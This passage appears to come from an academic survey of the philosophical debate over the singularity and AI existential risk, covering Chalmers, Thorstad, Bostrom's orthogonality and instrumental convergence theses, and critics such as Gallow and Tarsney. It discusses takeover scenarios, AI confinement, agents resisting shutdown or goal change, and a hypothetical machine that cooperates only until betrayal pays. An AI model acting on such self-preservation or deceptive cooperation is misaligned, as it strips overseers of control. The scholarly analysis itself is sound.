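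Chalmers answered that intelligence is not the same as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be in the Turing class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. Besides, the theorem covers only what a machine can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, a Turing-class AI with control of physical equipment might use them to build a higher-class machine. And if human brains rely on such processes, engineers could presumably use them too. The distinction between intelligence and class is enough to defeat the main objection, because AI++ has to be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, which doesn't require solving uncomputable problems.

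McDermott, an AI researcher, said the argument was unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers pointed out that he had defined each new machine as better than its maker by at least a fixed amount, so the increases in his series could not shrink to nothing. He is right, but the definition doesn't guarantee that any such machine exists. McDermott's worry, that the increases might shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, can be restated as a doubt about whether the next machine in the series would ever appear. Chalmers accepted that someone could raise this doubt and referred back to his discussion of diminishing returns, which McDermott had not addressed.

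McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which would take only a small extension. As a fallback, he argued that a machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if it was no cleverer than they were. This may well be true, but in 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone did not count as intelligence. The fallback therefore supports a conclusion about speed rather than intelligence, though that conclusion might matter just as much.

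Prinz used Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which advanced civilisations may run so many simulated minds that we are probably among them. If so, Prinz reasoned, our superintelligent creators will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them. Chalmers doubted that they would. Scientists run large numbers of simulations overnight and look only at the statistics, and a simulation nobody is watching poses little danger to the people running it. Prinz also thought that disease, weapons or environmental destruction might destroy us first. Chalmers accepted this possibility, since his conclusion already made an exception for such defeaters.

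According to Chalmers, Dennett made only one concrete objection, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. Most of Dennett's commentary was about consciousness. He read the article as a mystery story that was really about Chalmers's views on consciousness, and Chalmers said this was a misreading.

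Unlike most of the sceptics, the economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He argued that intelligence is already growing, through cultural development and a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade (the "Flynn effect"), and that this growth would eventually lead to AI++ by itself. Chalmers answered that Hanson had left out the time frame. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but nowhere near AI++, which is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

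A sympathetic commentary by Shulman and Bostrom changed Chalmers's position most visibly. They examined his argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. Intelligence might evolve only by an extraordinary fluke, on very few planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our own evolution is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers thought some evidence avoided this problem, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, but he still decided to rank the evolutionary argument below the one from brain emulation.

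One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. Chalmers turned it into a parody of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that would leave present-day education far behind.

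Hardly anyone would expect an explosion in teaching ability. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The brain's limits might also make returns diminish. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's conclusion believable. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody needs a reason to think that designing machines is different from teaching. There are possible reasons, such as that a machine designer isn't limited to the human brain, but they have to be argued for, and they amount to a defence of the proportionality thesis.

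### What the commentators left alone

None of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this a "mild disappointment", because he thought that the success of his argument and the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

Only three articles were mainly about how to make a singularity go well, and none was by an academic philosopher. This is partly because Chalmers's own article, as he admits, said least about such questions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would have a more intelligent system that it could not control. He thought that only an enormous coordinated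 project could prevent this, and that a single breakaway group could spoil it.

Hanson compared the conflict between humans and machines to the one between generations. He argued that contracts and laws allow older people to live among younger and stronger ones, and that similar arrangements could protect humans. Chalmers replied that AI+ would have a far greater advantage in power than the young do. Humans may have little to offer such machines in exchange, and the machines may have little reason to respect human law, as indigenous peoples have often found with invaders. Whether a legal bargain would work depends on the machines' values, so Chalmers thought people would still have to get those values roughly right. Roman Yampolskiy, the third contributor on this subject, analysed the problem of keeping an AI system confined.

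Two commentators questioned whether anybody should spend much time on the singularity. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was more important, and Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if others are more important. He argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He conceded that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of it.

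Someone who doubted all three premises could still accept the 1 per cent argument, provided their doubts fell short of near certainty. The argument does not support the premises themselves. It is a case for paying a few researchers, which was a reasonable aim in 2012.

### Thorstad's challenge

Twelve years after the symposium, Thorstad (2024) directly challenged the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He notes that critics had usually attacked the idea of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach the human level soon. For the sake of argument, he accepts the idea of general intelligence and grants that machines will soon reach the human level. He disputes the assumption that machine intelligence will then keep growing at a tremendous rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

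Thorstad's article appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal of analytic philosophy. In the abstract of a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) had called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published abstract he calls them "undersupported". He softened little else, and still writes in the published version that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

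Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down. One is that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive, and they made up for it with more labour and capital. Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can't speed up the part of an algorithm that takes a tenth of its running time, the whole can run at most ten times faster, however much they improve the rest. A third is that physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, will close off other routes to growth.

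The remaining reason is that computing power has had diminishing returns. Researchers have applied exponentially more of it to chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, but performance has improved only linearly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for chess, because each equal step in chess ratings multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad fairly asks believers to say which measure they mean, but his own evidence also depends on the choice of measure.

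Thorstad is more convincing about Turing. He argues that the comparison with an average person is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If the comparison is only about design ability, Turing's advantage was presumably large, and it isn't clear that his machines could design anything. These objections seem right, because one comparison between two humans can't show that machines will keep up the pace for perhaps dozens of generations. But it doesn't follow that they won't, and Chalmers had claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis.

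Economists' models of growth offer a way to be more exact about the fishing problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes one in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*β* measures how much harder ideas get to find as *A* rises. *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, more efficient software means more labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The rate of progress is then proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). Progress is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slower if *λ* is smaller. With *λ* at 0.8, there is an explosion if *β* is 0.5 and none if it is 1. In this model, an explosion is possible even if Thorstad is right that ideas keep getting harder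 to find, because the supply of researchers grows too. Ord cautions that the model is about efficiency rather than intelligence.

Ord also considers how long each round of improvement takes, which the proportionality thesis leaves out. Equations like this one treat improvement as continuous, and when *λ* exceeds *β* they predict infinite growth by a definite date. Real improvement comes in rounds. Ord proves that if rounds have any minimum length, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is, though it can still be faster than exponential. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. This counts against the most extreme forecasts, but Chalmers used "singularity" in a more moderate sense and needed only enough rounds to reach AI++. If each round brought a gain of 10 per cent and took a minimum time of six months, the 49 rounds would take about 25 years.

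Thorstad also considers what his doubts mean for the case that AI is an existential risk. He describes the best-known version, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as combining the singularity hypothesis with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Without a rapid intelligence explosion, its defenders would have to explain why one system would dominate the world even though its rivals and humans had time to respond, and how less capable machines could cause a catastrophe on that scale. They would also need a reason to act now, since later generations may understand the technology better. Thorstad acknowledges that some newer arguments for existential risk don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they have not yet met these challenges. His case doesn't affect the other two theses, so a machine could still have almost any goal and a reason to gather resources, but it might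 not be powerful enough to achieve much.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have replied with weaker versions of it. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Davidson and his co-author argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and faces less serious objections. They defend the strong version too, with evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the idea that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. This is a good deal less than Chalmers's conclusion. But a machine doesn't have to be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice to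 be dangerous, so a burst of improvement that stopped well before AI++ might be enough.

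## Bostrom and Dreyfus in Minds and Machines, 2012

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* appeared in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a journal for AI, philosophy and cognitive science. Chalmers had asked whether superintelligent machines would come; Bostrom's paper assumes they will and discusses what they would want. The next article in the issue was by Hubert Dreyfus, by then AI's best-known philosophical critic. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he had advised as early as 1965 that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence. He recommended instead that researchers aim for a partnership in which computers processed symbols and people did the rest.

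### The Thessaloniki conference

The issue grew out of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Vincent Müller organised in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. According to the PT-AI website, the conference would try to set the field's agenda and gather many of its "key players". Dreyfus was one of three keynote speakers. Bostrom was one of ten other invited speakers and sat on the 30-member programme committee. One of the sponsors was an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology.

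Bostrom therefore had a place at the conference before anybody judged his paper. According to the website, though, the authors had passed two stages of review, which fits with his thanks to three referees. The contents page of the issue, *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (Müller 2012), lists papers by five of the thirteen keynote and invited speakers. The other eight may have failed review, declined or published elsewhere, so this count doesn't show how strict the referees were. Springer published further papers in a companion book, including one by Roman Yampolskiy on machine ethics, and Müller held a second conference at Oxford in 2013.

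In his introduction, Müller describes several directions AI might take, including a return to the original dream of a universal intelligence. He connects this with the "now acceptable notion" of machines surpassing human intelligence, which he says is central to both Bostrom's paper and Dreyfus's. "Acceptable" is a striking word from the organiser of a mainstream conference, though Müller had invited both men and was hardly neutral. It also means only that philosophers could now discuss the idea without embarrassment. Müller describes Bostrom's paper in half a sentence, saying it is about how intelligence relates to goals, and doesn't mention the danger. He says more about Dreyfus, who after 40 years could have relied on his past work but had continued his criticism up to the present.

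The other three papers were about whether human thought is systematic, how to build a robot that feels, and which physical systems compute. Bostrom's was the only paper in the issue about machines that might destroy humanity.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that nearly any combination of the two is possible, but he lists a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent's goal must also be connected to the way it makes decisions, which may take some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Most of these exceptions apply to unintelligent agents with complicated goals, so they offer little reassurance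 to anyone worried about intelligent agents with simple goals.

The positive argument for the thesis is very short: a search for good plans can serve any goal. Bostrom spends most of his effort on one objection, that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs, and that these beliefs might bring certain motives. Hume's theory would block the second step, because it says beliefs can't motivate without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he offers three ways in which the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong:

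1. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
2. The agent might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. The agent might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, although it still searches effectively for ways to reach its goal.

Any one of these would be enough to support the thesis, but Bostrom says only that each might be true. The first is the easiest to accept, because people already do things they believe to be wrong when they want something badly enough. The second raises an awkward question for a moral realist, which is why a mind that can learn all of physics would fail to learn that cruelty is wrong. Bostrom answers that understanding moral facts might take some extra faculty, which a superb planner could lack. The third comes close to assuming the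 conclusion, since it works only if somebody could build such a system to pursue any given goal. Philosophers who think that intelligence brings morality later challenged the thesis, and Stuart Armstrong defended it.

Bostrom explains what he means by intelligence with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his point is only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. The man might be excellent at finding means to his ends, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires nothing more.

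That definition lets Bostrom set aside Kant's kind of rationality, but it also makes the thesis less surprising. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, one would hardly expect it to determine which goals an agent has. It remains an open question whether that skill can grow to superhuman levels without bringing the other kinds of understanding with it. Bostrom gives reasons to think it might, but does not prove that it can.

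Bostrom adds that it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

### Five things a machine would want

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. And if nobody knows its goals, one can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is about this last method. In it, Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for a "wide range" of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

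Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. He gives five examples of things that almost any agent would have reason to want.

The simplest instrumental goal is self-preservation, for the same reason as in Omohundro's chess example. Bostrom claims only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents whose goals concern the future would care about survival "to some degree".

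Bostrom uses "goal-content integrity" to mean keeping one's final goals unchanged, which Omohundro had also expected. For software this may matter more than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. Bostrom allows exceptions much like Omohundro's and adds others. An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. It might also change its goals because somebody else wants it to. People sometimes knowingly change their goals, as when a person who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

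Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning and information usually lead to better decisions. But they also take time and storage, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need them. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less need for it. He expects an agent to want enhancement very strongly only if it has open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the whole future.

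Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But whether a technology is better depends on whose goals are being considered, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have understood their own interests well. Bostrom makes his strongest claim about a "singleton", here a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which he argues would have reason to perfect technologies such as self-copying spacecraft. Even a singleton might decide against a technology that required too many resources or could help rebels if its control ever weakened.

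Bostrom's last example is resources, which he argues a machine might want in large amounts even if it had no neighbours. People who have enough to live on often want more for the sake of status, but a machine could have other reasons. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and launching a single self-copying probe could be enough to colonise much of the universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter for defences, or for computers that worked out how to run the planet better. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck the count, because each check would make it slightly more confident and it might have no better use for the resources.

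Agents that can't easily gather resources may find it isn't worth the effort, and latecomers may find that their competitors have taken everything. Bostrom admits that other superintelligences may exist, and that this possibility complicates the argument in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

These exceptions limit the cases in which the argument is alarming. Almost any agent has some reason to want more resources, but so does almost any shopkeeper, and that alone is no cause for alarm. In Bostrom's examples, the reason becomes overwhelming when the agent has no rivals and can expand while giving up almost nothing. An intelligence explosion might well put a machine in that position. But Bostrom doesn't argue in the article that there will be one, so his most frightening case depends on a claim that needs support from elsewhere.

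In his conclusion, Bostrom imagines a machine that calculates digits of pi and serves people well only because this is the best way to get more digits. Its good conduct can't be relied on to last, because if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

### Dreyfus on first steps

Dreyfus's article, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, is about how people come to expect such machines. He argues that AI researchers in the 1960s were, without realising it, looking for the features, rules and representations that would turn rationalist philosophy into a research programme, and that this condemned them to failure. At about the same time, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified what he called the "first step fallacy". A researcher gets a program to handle an easy case and calls it a first step towards general intelligence,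 which assumes that there is a last step. But early progress doesn't show that a project will succeed, just as climbing a hill doesn't show that someone can reach the sky by climbing further.

Dreyfus is right that early success can't by itself show that a method will eventually produce AI, but it can't show that the method will fail either. Pointing out Bar-Hillel's fallacy is therefore not enough to support Dreyfus's conclusion that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. He would also need his separate argument against rationalism and some reason to think that every other approach has the same fault. The fallacy doesn't affect everyone who expected AI, either. Chalmers, whose singularity article is in Dreyfus's list of references, had based his case mainly on the possibility of simulating a brain, not on the success of existing programs.

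The force of the warning also depends on how many steps people have already taken. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, could describe systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries it out and adjusts to the results. Such systems don't prove that the last step is possible, but they are much better evidence than Bar-Hillel had.

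Bostrom's two theses could both be true even if Dreyfus was right about AI, because neither is a claim about whether researchers are making progress. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. The convergence thesis is about what an agent would have reason to do if it had goals and was clever enough to see how to reach them. Dreyfus's argument bears only on whether people should spend time on the theses, and on any forecast of when they will matter.

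A different objection from Dreyfus's own tradition would apply to the orthogonality thesis. Dreyfus drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, and a philosopher working from them might argue that nobody can cope with an open-ended world unless things matter to them as they do to a creature with a body, needs and an upbringing. General intelligence would then come with many concerns, and a brilliant machine that cared only about pi would be impossible. Bostrom's third route partly answers this, because it allows for minds that work in some completely different way, but he would still have to show that such minds could be generally intelligent.

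Dreyfus ends by attributing the excitement about the singularity to a meeting of religion and technology. He says that hard-headed materialists can't bear to grow old and die, so they hope to turn into information, as Google turns old books into digital ones. He suggests that we accept being finite and perhaps even enjoy it. This may be a fair response to Ray Kurzweil, the subject of some of the press coverage Dreyfus cites. It doesn't fit Bostrom, who doesn't promise eternal life in his article and notes in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". The two articles are not an exchange, although they appear side by side, because Dreyfus cites nothing by Bostrom.

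### From useful to likely

Bostrom's wording became standard. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading statement of the thesis and quotes it from the 2012 article, as does Tarsney. Other philosophers know it from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which repeats it almost word for word. Bostrom wrote in the article that the two theses "point to some potential dangers", but in the book he sees the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Recent critics mostly have this stronger claim in mind.

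Critics have questioned the word "implying" in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would be useful to them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad also observes that many later statements of the thesis say only that certain things are useful, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them.

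Bostrom mentions costs under several of his five headings, but argues that they will be low for a superintelligence with advanced technology. Gallow objects that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires, which we can't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. The objection is only partly convincing. Better technology saves time and energy, which are useful for most goals, but it wouldn't lower the cost of harming people for an agent that minded harming them.

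In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin criticizes the first half of the thesis, arguing that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For example, anyone who says that more computers raise the chance of success has to say what that chance is being compared with. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and doubts that the existing ones can support the dangerous form of convergence.

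Gallow's main contribution is to test the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible world gets a score for how well it satisfies her desires, and she picks the act with the highest expected score. The scores are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average. Each world's description includes the act she chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world.

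If Sia compares any two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. It makes no difference if one of them is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. With three or more options, however, some biases appear:

- She leans towards acts that leave less to chance, if the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain and another might lead to any of four, with equal probability. The average of four independent scores varies only half as much as one score, so the certain act is more often the best option (and more often the worst).
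- She leans towards acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take one of five prizes but has to decide about each before seeing the next day's offer, the first is worth taking only if she likes it better than the other four. With scores drawn from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in five, so she will probably wait.
- In many decisions, she leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose between *a* and *b*, but with new ones she would certainly choose *a*. Changing is best only if she prefers "change and get *a*" to both of the worlds she could reach by not changing. If the three scores come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three.

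Of the biases Gallow finds, only desire preservation is on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He gives a case where a bias towards having more choices works against survival, though it might seem to favour it. An agent called Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will very probably say neither.

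How much this weakens Bostrom's thesis depends on whether random desires are the right test. A pi machine gives the same score to all worlds with the same number of digits, so extra computers help it in many of them. Gallow's random draw gives worlds unrelated scores, so it would almost never produce an agent like that, or one that wanted anything we would recognise as a goal. His coin-toss result is therefore less damaging than it first appears. But he has shown that the thesis does not hold for desires in general, and Bostrom never said which "wide range" of goals he meant or how likely a real machine is to have one of them.

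In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject even the item that Gallow keeps. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent should take the means to a goal while it has that goal, but once it has given the goal up, it can no longer fail to pursue it. This is a good point about what counts as irrational, but it may not help much in practice. An agent that compares its options by its present goals will rate changing those goals lower before it acts, as Omohundro's book-loving agent does.

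Computer scientists had meanwhile tried to prove a version of the thesis. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. In one of their examples, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that has slightly more options, or shut down for good. Their theorem is, roughly, that for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. In this sense, most ways of assigning the rewards favour not shutting down.

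Thorstad answers by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles of the agent's rewards favour going there. If that is a good prediction, there is an easy way to make machines safe. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was also a poor way to predict that agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, so if those favour being off, it doesn't matter that most shuffled versions would not.

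Tarsney thinks the critics have shown that the usual arguments are incomplete, but not that the idea behind them is false. He uses decision trees to model an agent that maximises expected utility and may have any final goals over a finite set of outcomes. He defines power in several ways and shows that each kind is useful, to varying degrees, for most randomly chosen goals. But he proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. Without knowing what an agent wants, for instance, one may be unable to say whether a fortune or a laboratory would give it more power. The uncertainty shrinks for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the agent wants. This fits Bostrom's article well, because Bostrom's strongest examples are also about an agent that nobody can oppose.

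Even when power is useful to an agent, the agent may not seek much of it. Many people want more money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says that an argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which needs much more support than the claim that they would find power useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that builds on the convergence thesis, concedes that showing which way an agent is pushed, without showing how strongly, gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

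Thorstad also doubts that real systems will have goals crude enough for such extremes. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a machine can understand an instruction without taking it absurdly literally, which was harder to imagine in 2012. It is weak evidence about what a machine would do with the power to act, because Bostrom's pi machine would have had good reason to give the same answer while it still depended on people's cooperation.

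## Singularity Hypotheses and its paired commentaries, 2012

Eden, Moor and colleagues wanted the contributors to *Singularity Hypotheses* to argue with each other, unlike Bostrom and Dreyfus, who had appeared side by side in a journal without answering each other. The editors therefore printed short commentaries after most of the chapters. The chapter authors included Omohundro, Yudkowsky and three people from Yudkowsky's institute. Several of the critics were philosophers or computer scientists at universities.

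Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, edited *Singularity Hypotheses* with three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Steinhart had already contributed to the symposium on Chalmers. Springer dated the book 2012, although its website lists the publication date as April 2013. The book belongs to the Frontiers Collection, a series on open problems in science for scientifically literate non-specialists. Most of the series editors were physicists.

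### What the editors asked for

In their overview, the editors ask, "Existential risk or cultist fantasy?" They thought the singularity had to be restated as a coherent, falsifiable claim before scientists could study it. They therefore put 15 questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, mathematicians, philosophers and futurists. They asked, for example, what evidence points to a singularity by 2050, whether Moore's law is on a par with the laws of thermodynamics, and which conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion. They included one question about the consequences for ethics, politics, warfare and much else, but did not ask what a superintelligent machine would want or whether its makers could choose its goals.

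The editors chose contributors before receiving their chapters. On their web page for the book, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, they say they invited "prominent thinkers who actively investigate these questions", and they call the essays and commentaries peer-reviewed. Anonymous reviewers read at least one chapter, whose authors thank them. As with the symposium on Chalmers, the contributors were chosen for their interest, so their views don't show what philosophers in general believed. But the editors gave sceptics the longest of the book's four parts, about 140 pages.

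Part I is about whether superintelligent machines are likely, and Part II is about the values they would have. Part III, which includes a chapter by David Pearce, is about humans who become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or copying them into computers. Part IV is by sceptics, many of whom attack what the editors call the Argument from Acceleration. According to this argument, technological progress has long been accelerating, there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades, and the result will transform bodies, minds and societies. Kurzweil used it to predict a singularity around 2045. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this trend, because it starts from machines that can design machines.

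Seventeen of the 19 chapters after the overview have at least one commentary, and there are 21 commentaries in all. Supporters of the singularity wrote most of the replies to the sceptics. The novelist Vernor Vinge answered three of them, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky answered one each. In Part II, Jordi Vallverdú replied to a chapter on machine ethics, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach replied to Omohundro, and Allen alone replied to Yudkowsky. Chalmers had been able to answer his critics, but this book printed no rejoinders to the commentaries.

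The pairings in print match the editors' online table of contents for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, but Omohundro's title changed from "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence" online to "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good" in print. The older title still appears in the printed heading of Allen and Wallach's commentary and in at least one library's catalogue entry for *Singularity Hypotheses*.

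### Four claims in one chapter

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argue for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They argue that this AI could destroy everything people value unless somebody controls the process. They define intelligence much as Bostrom does, as skill at reaching goals, but they divide by the resources used, so if two agents are equally successful, the one that needs less time and computing power is more intelligent.

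They make only modest claims about when AI will arrive. In a footnote, they imagine tossing a weighted coin every year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with heads meaning that human-level AI arrives. If the chance of heads were 10 per cent, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only about 0.3 per cent, so 10 per cent is almost certainly wrong. If the chance were 1 per cent, that probability would be 57 per cent. A much smaller chance of heads would raise it to nearly 100 per cent, which is less than double. The record is therefore strong evidence against AI arriving next year, but it is barely any help in deciding between a wait of 200 years and one of two million.

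Muehlhauser and Salamon then list things that might slow AI research down, such as the easy discoveries running out, or speed it up. In one of their examples, IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, and six years later Deep Junior did it with a hundredth of that. They conclude that nobody should be 90 per cent confident that AI will arrive this century, or that it won't. They admit that this claim "is not scientific", because technological forecasting isn't good enough yet.

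Their case for superhuman AI depends less than Chalmers's on each machine designing a cleverer one. They emphasise the advantages any human-level program would have over a person. A program can move to faster hardware, whereas signals in the brain travel at 75 metres per second or less. Education improves one person at a time, but if one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the quarrels that make human organisations inefficient. These advantages could make a population of machines very powerful even if no single one was much cleverer than a human.

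Muehlhauser and Salamon mostly refer readers to Chalmers for the intelligence explosion itself, but they take a useful point about bottlenecks from Robin Hanson. If machines do half the work of designing AI at enormous speed, and humans do the rest at the usual pace, the whole job can go at most twice as fast. Raising the machines' share from 50 to 51 per cent hardly changes this limit, but raising it from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it, from 50 times to 100 times, and at 100 per cent this bottleneck disappears. Progress might therefore seem slow until machines do nearly all the work. The calculation doesn't cover whether ideas would get harder to find afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon count this as an obstacle on the way to human-level AI, but they don't discuss whether it would still slow progress after machines take over the research.

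They take the other three claims from Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so the chapter contains all four of the early claims in 18 pages, not counting references. They also say the convergent goals suggest that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction". Bostrom made a similar claim in his book two years later.

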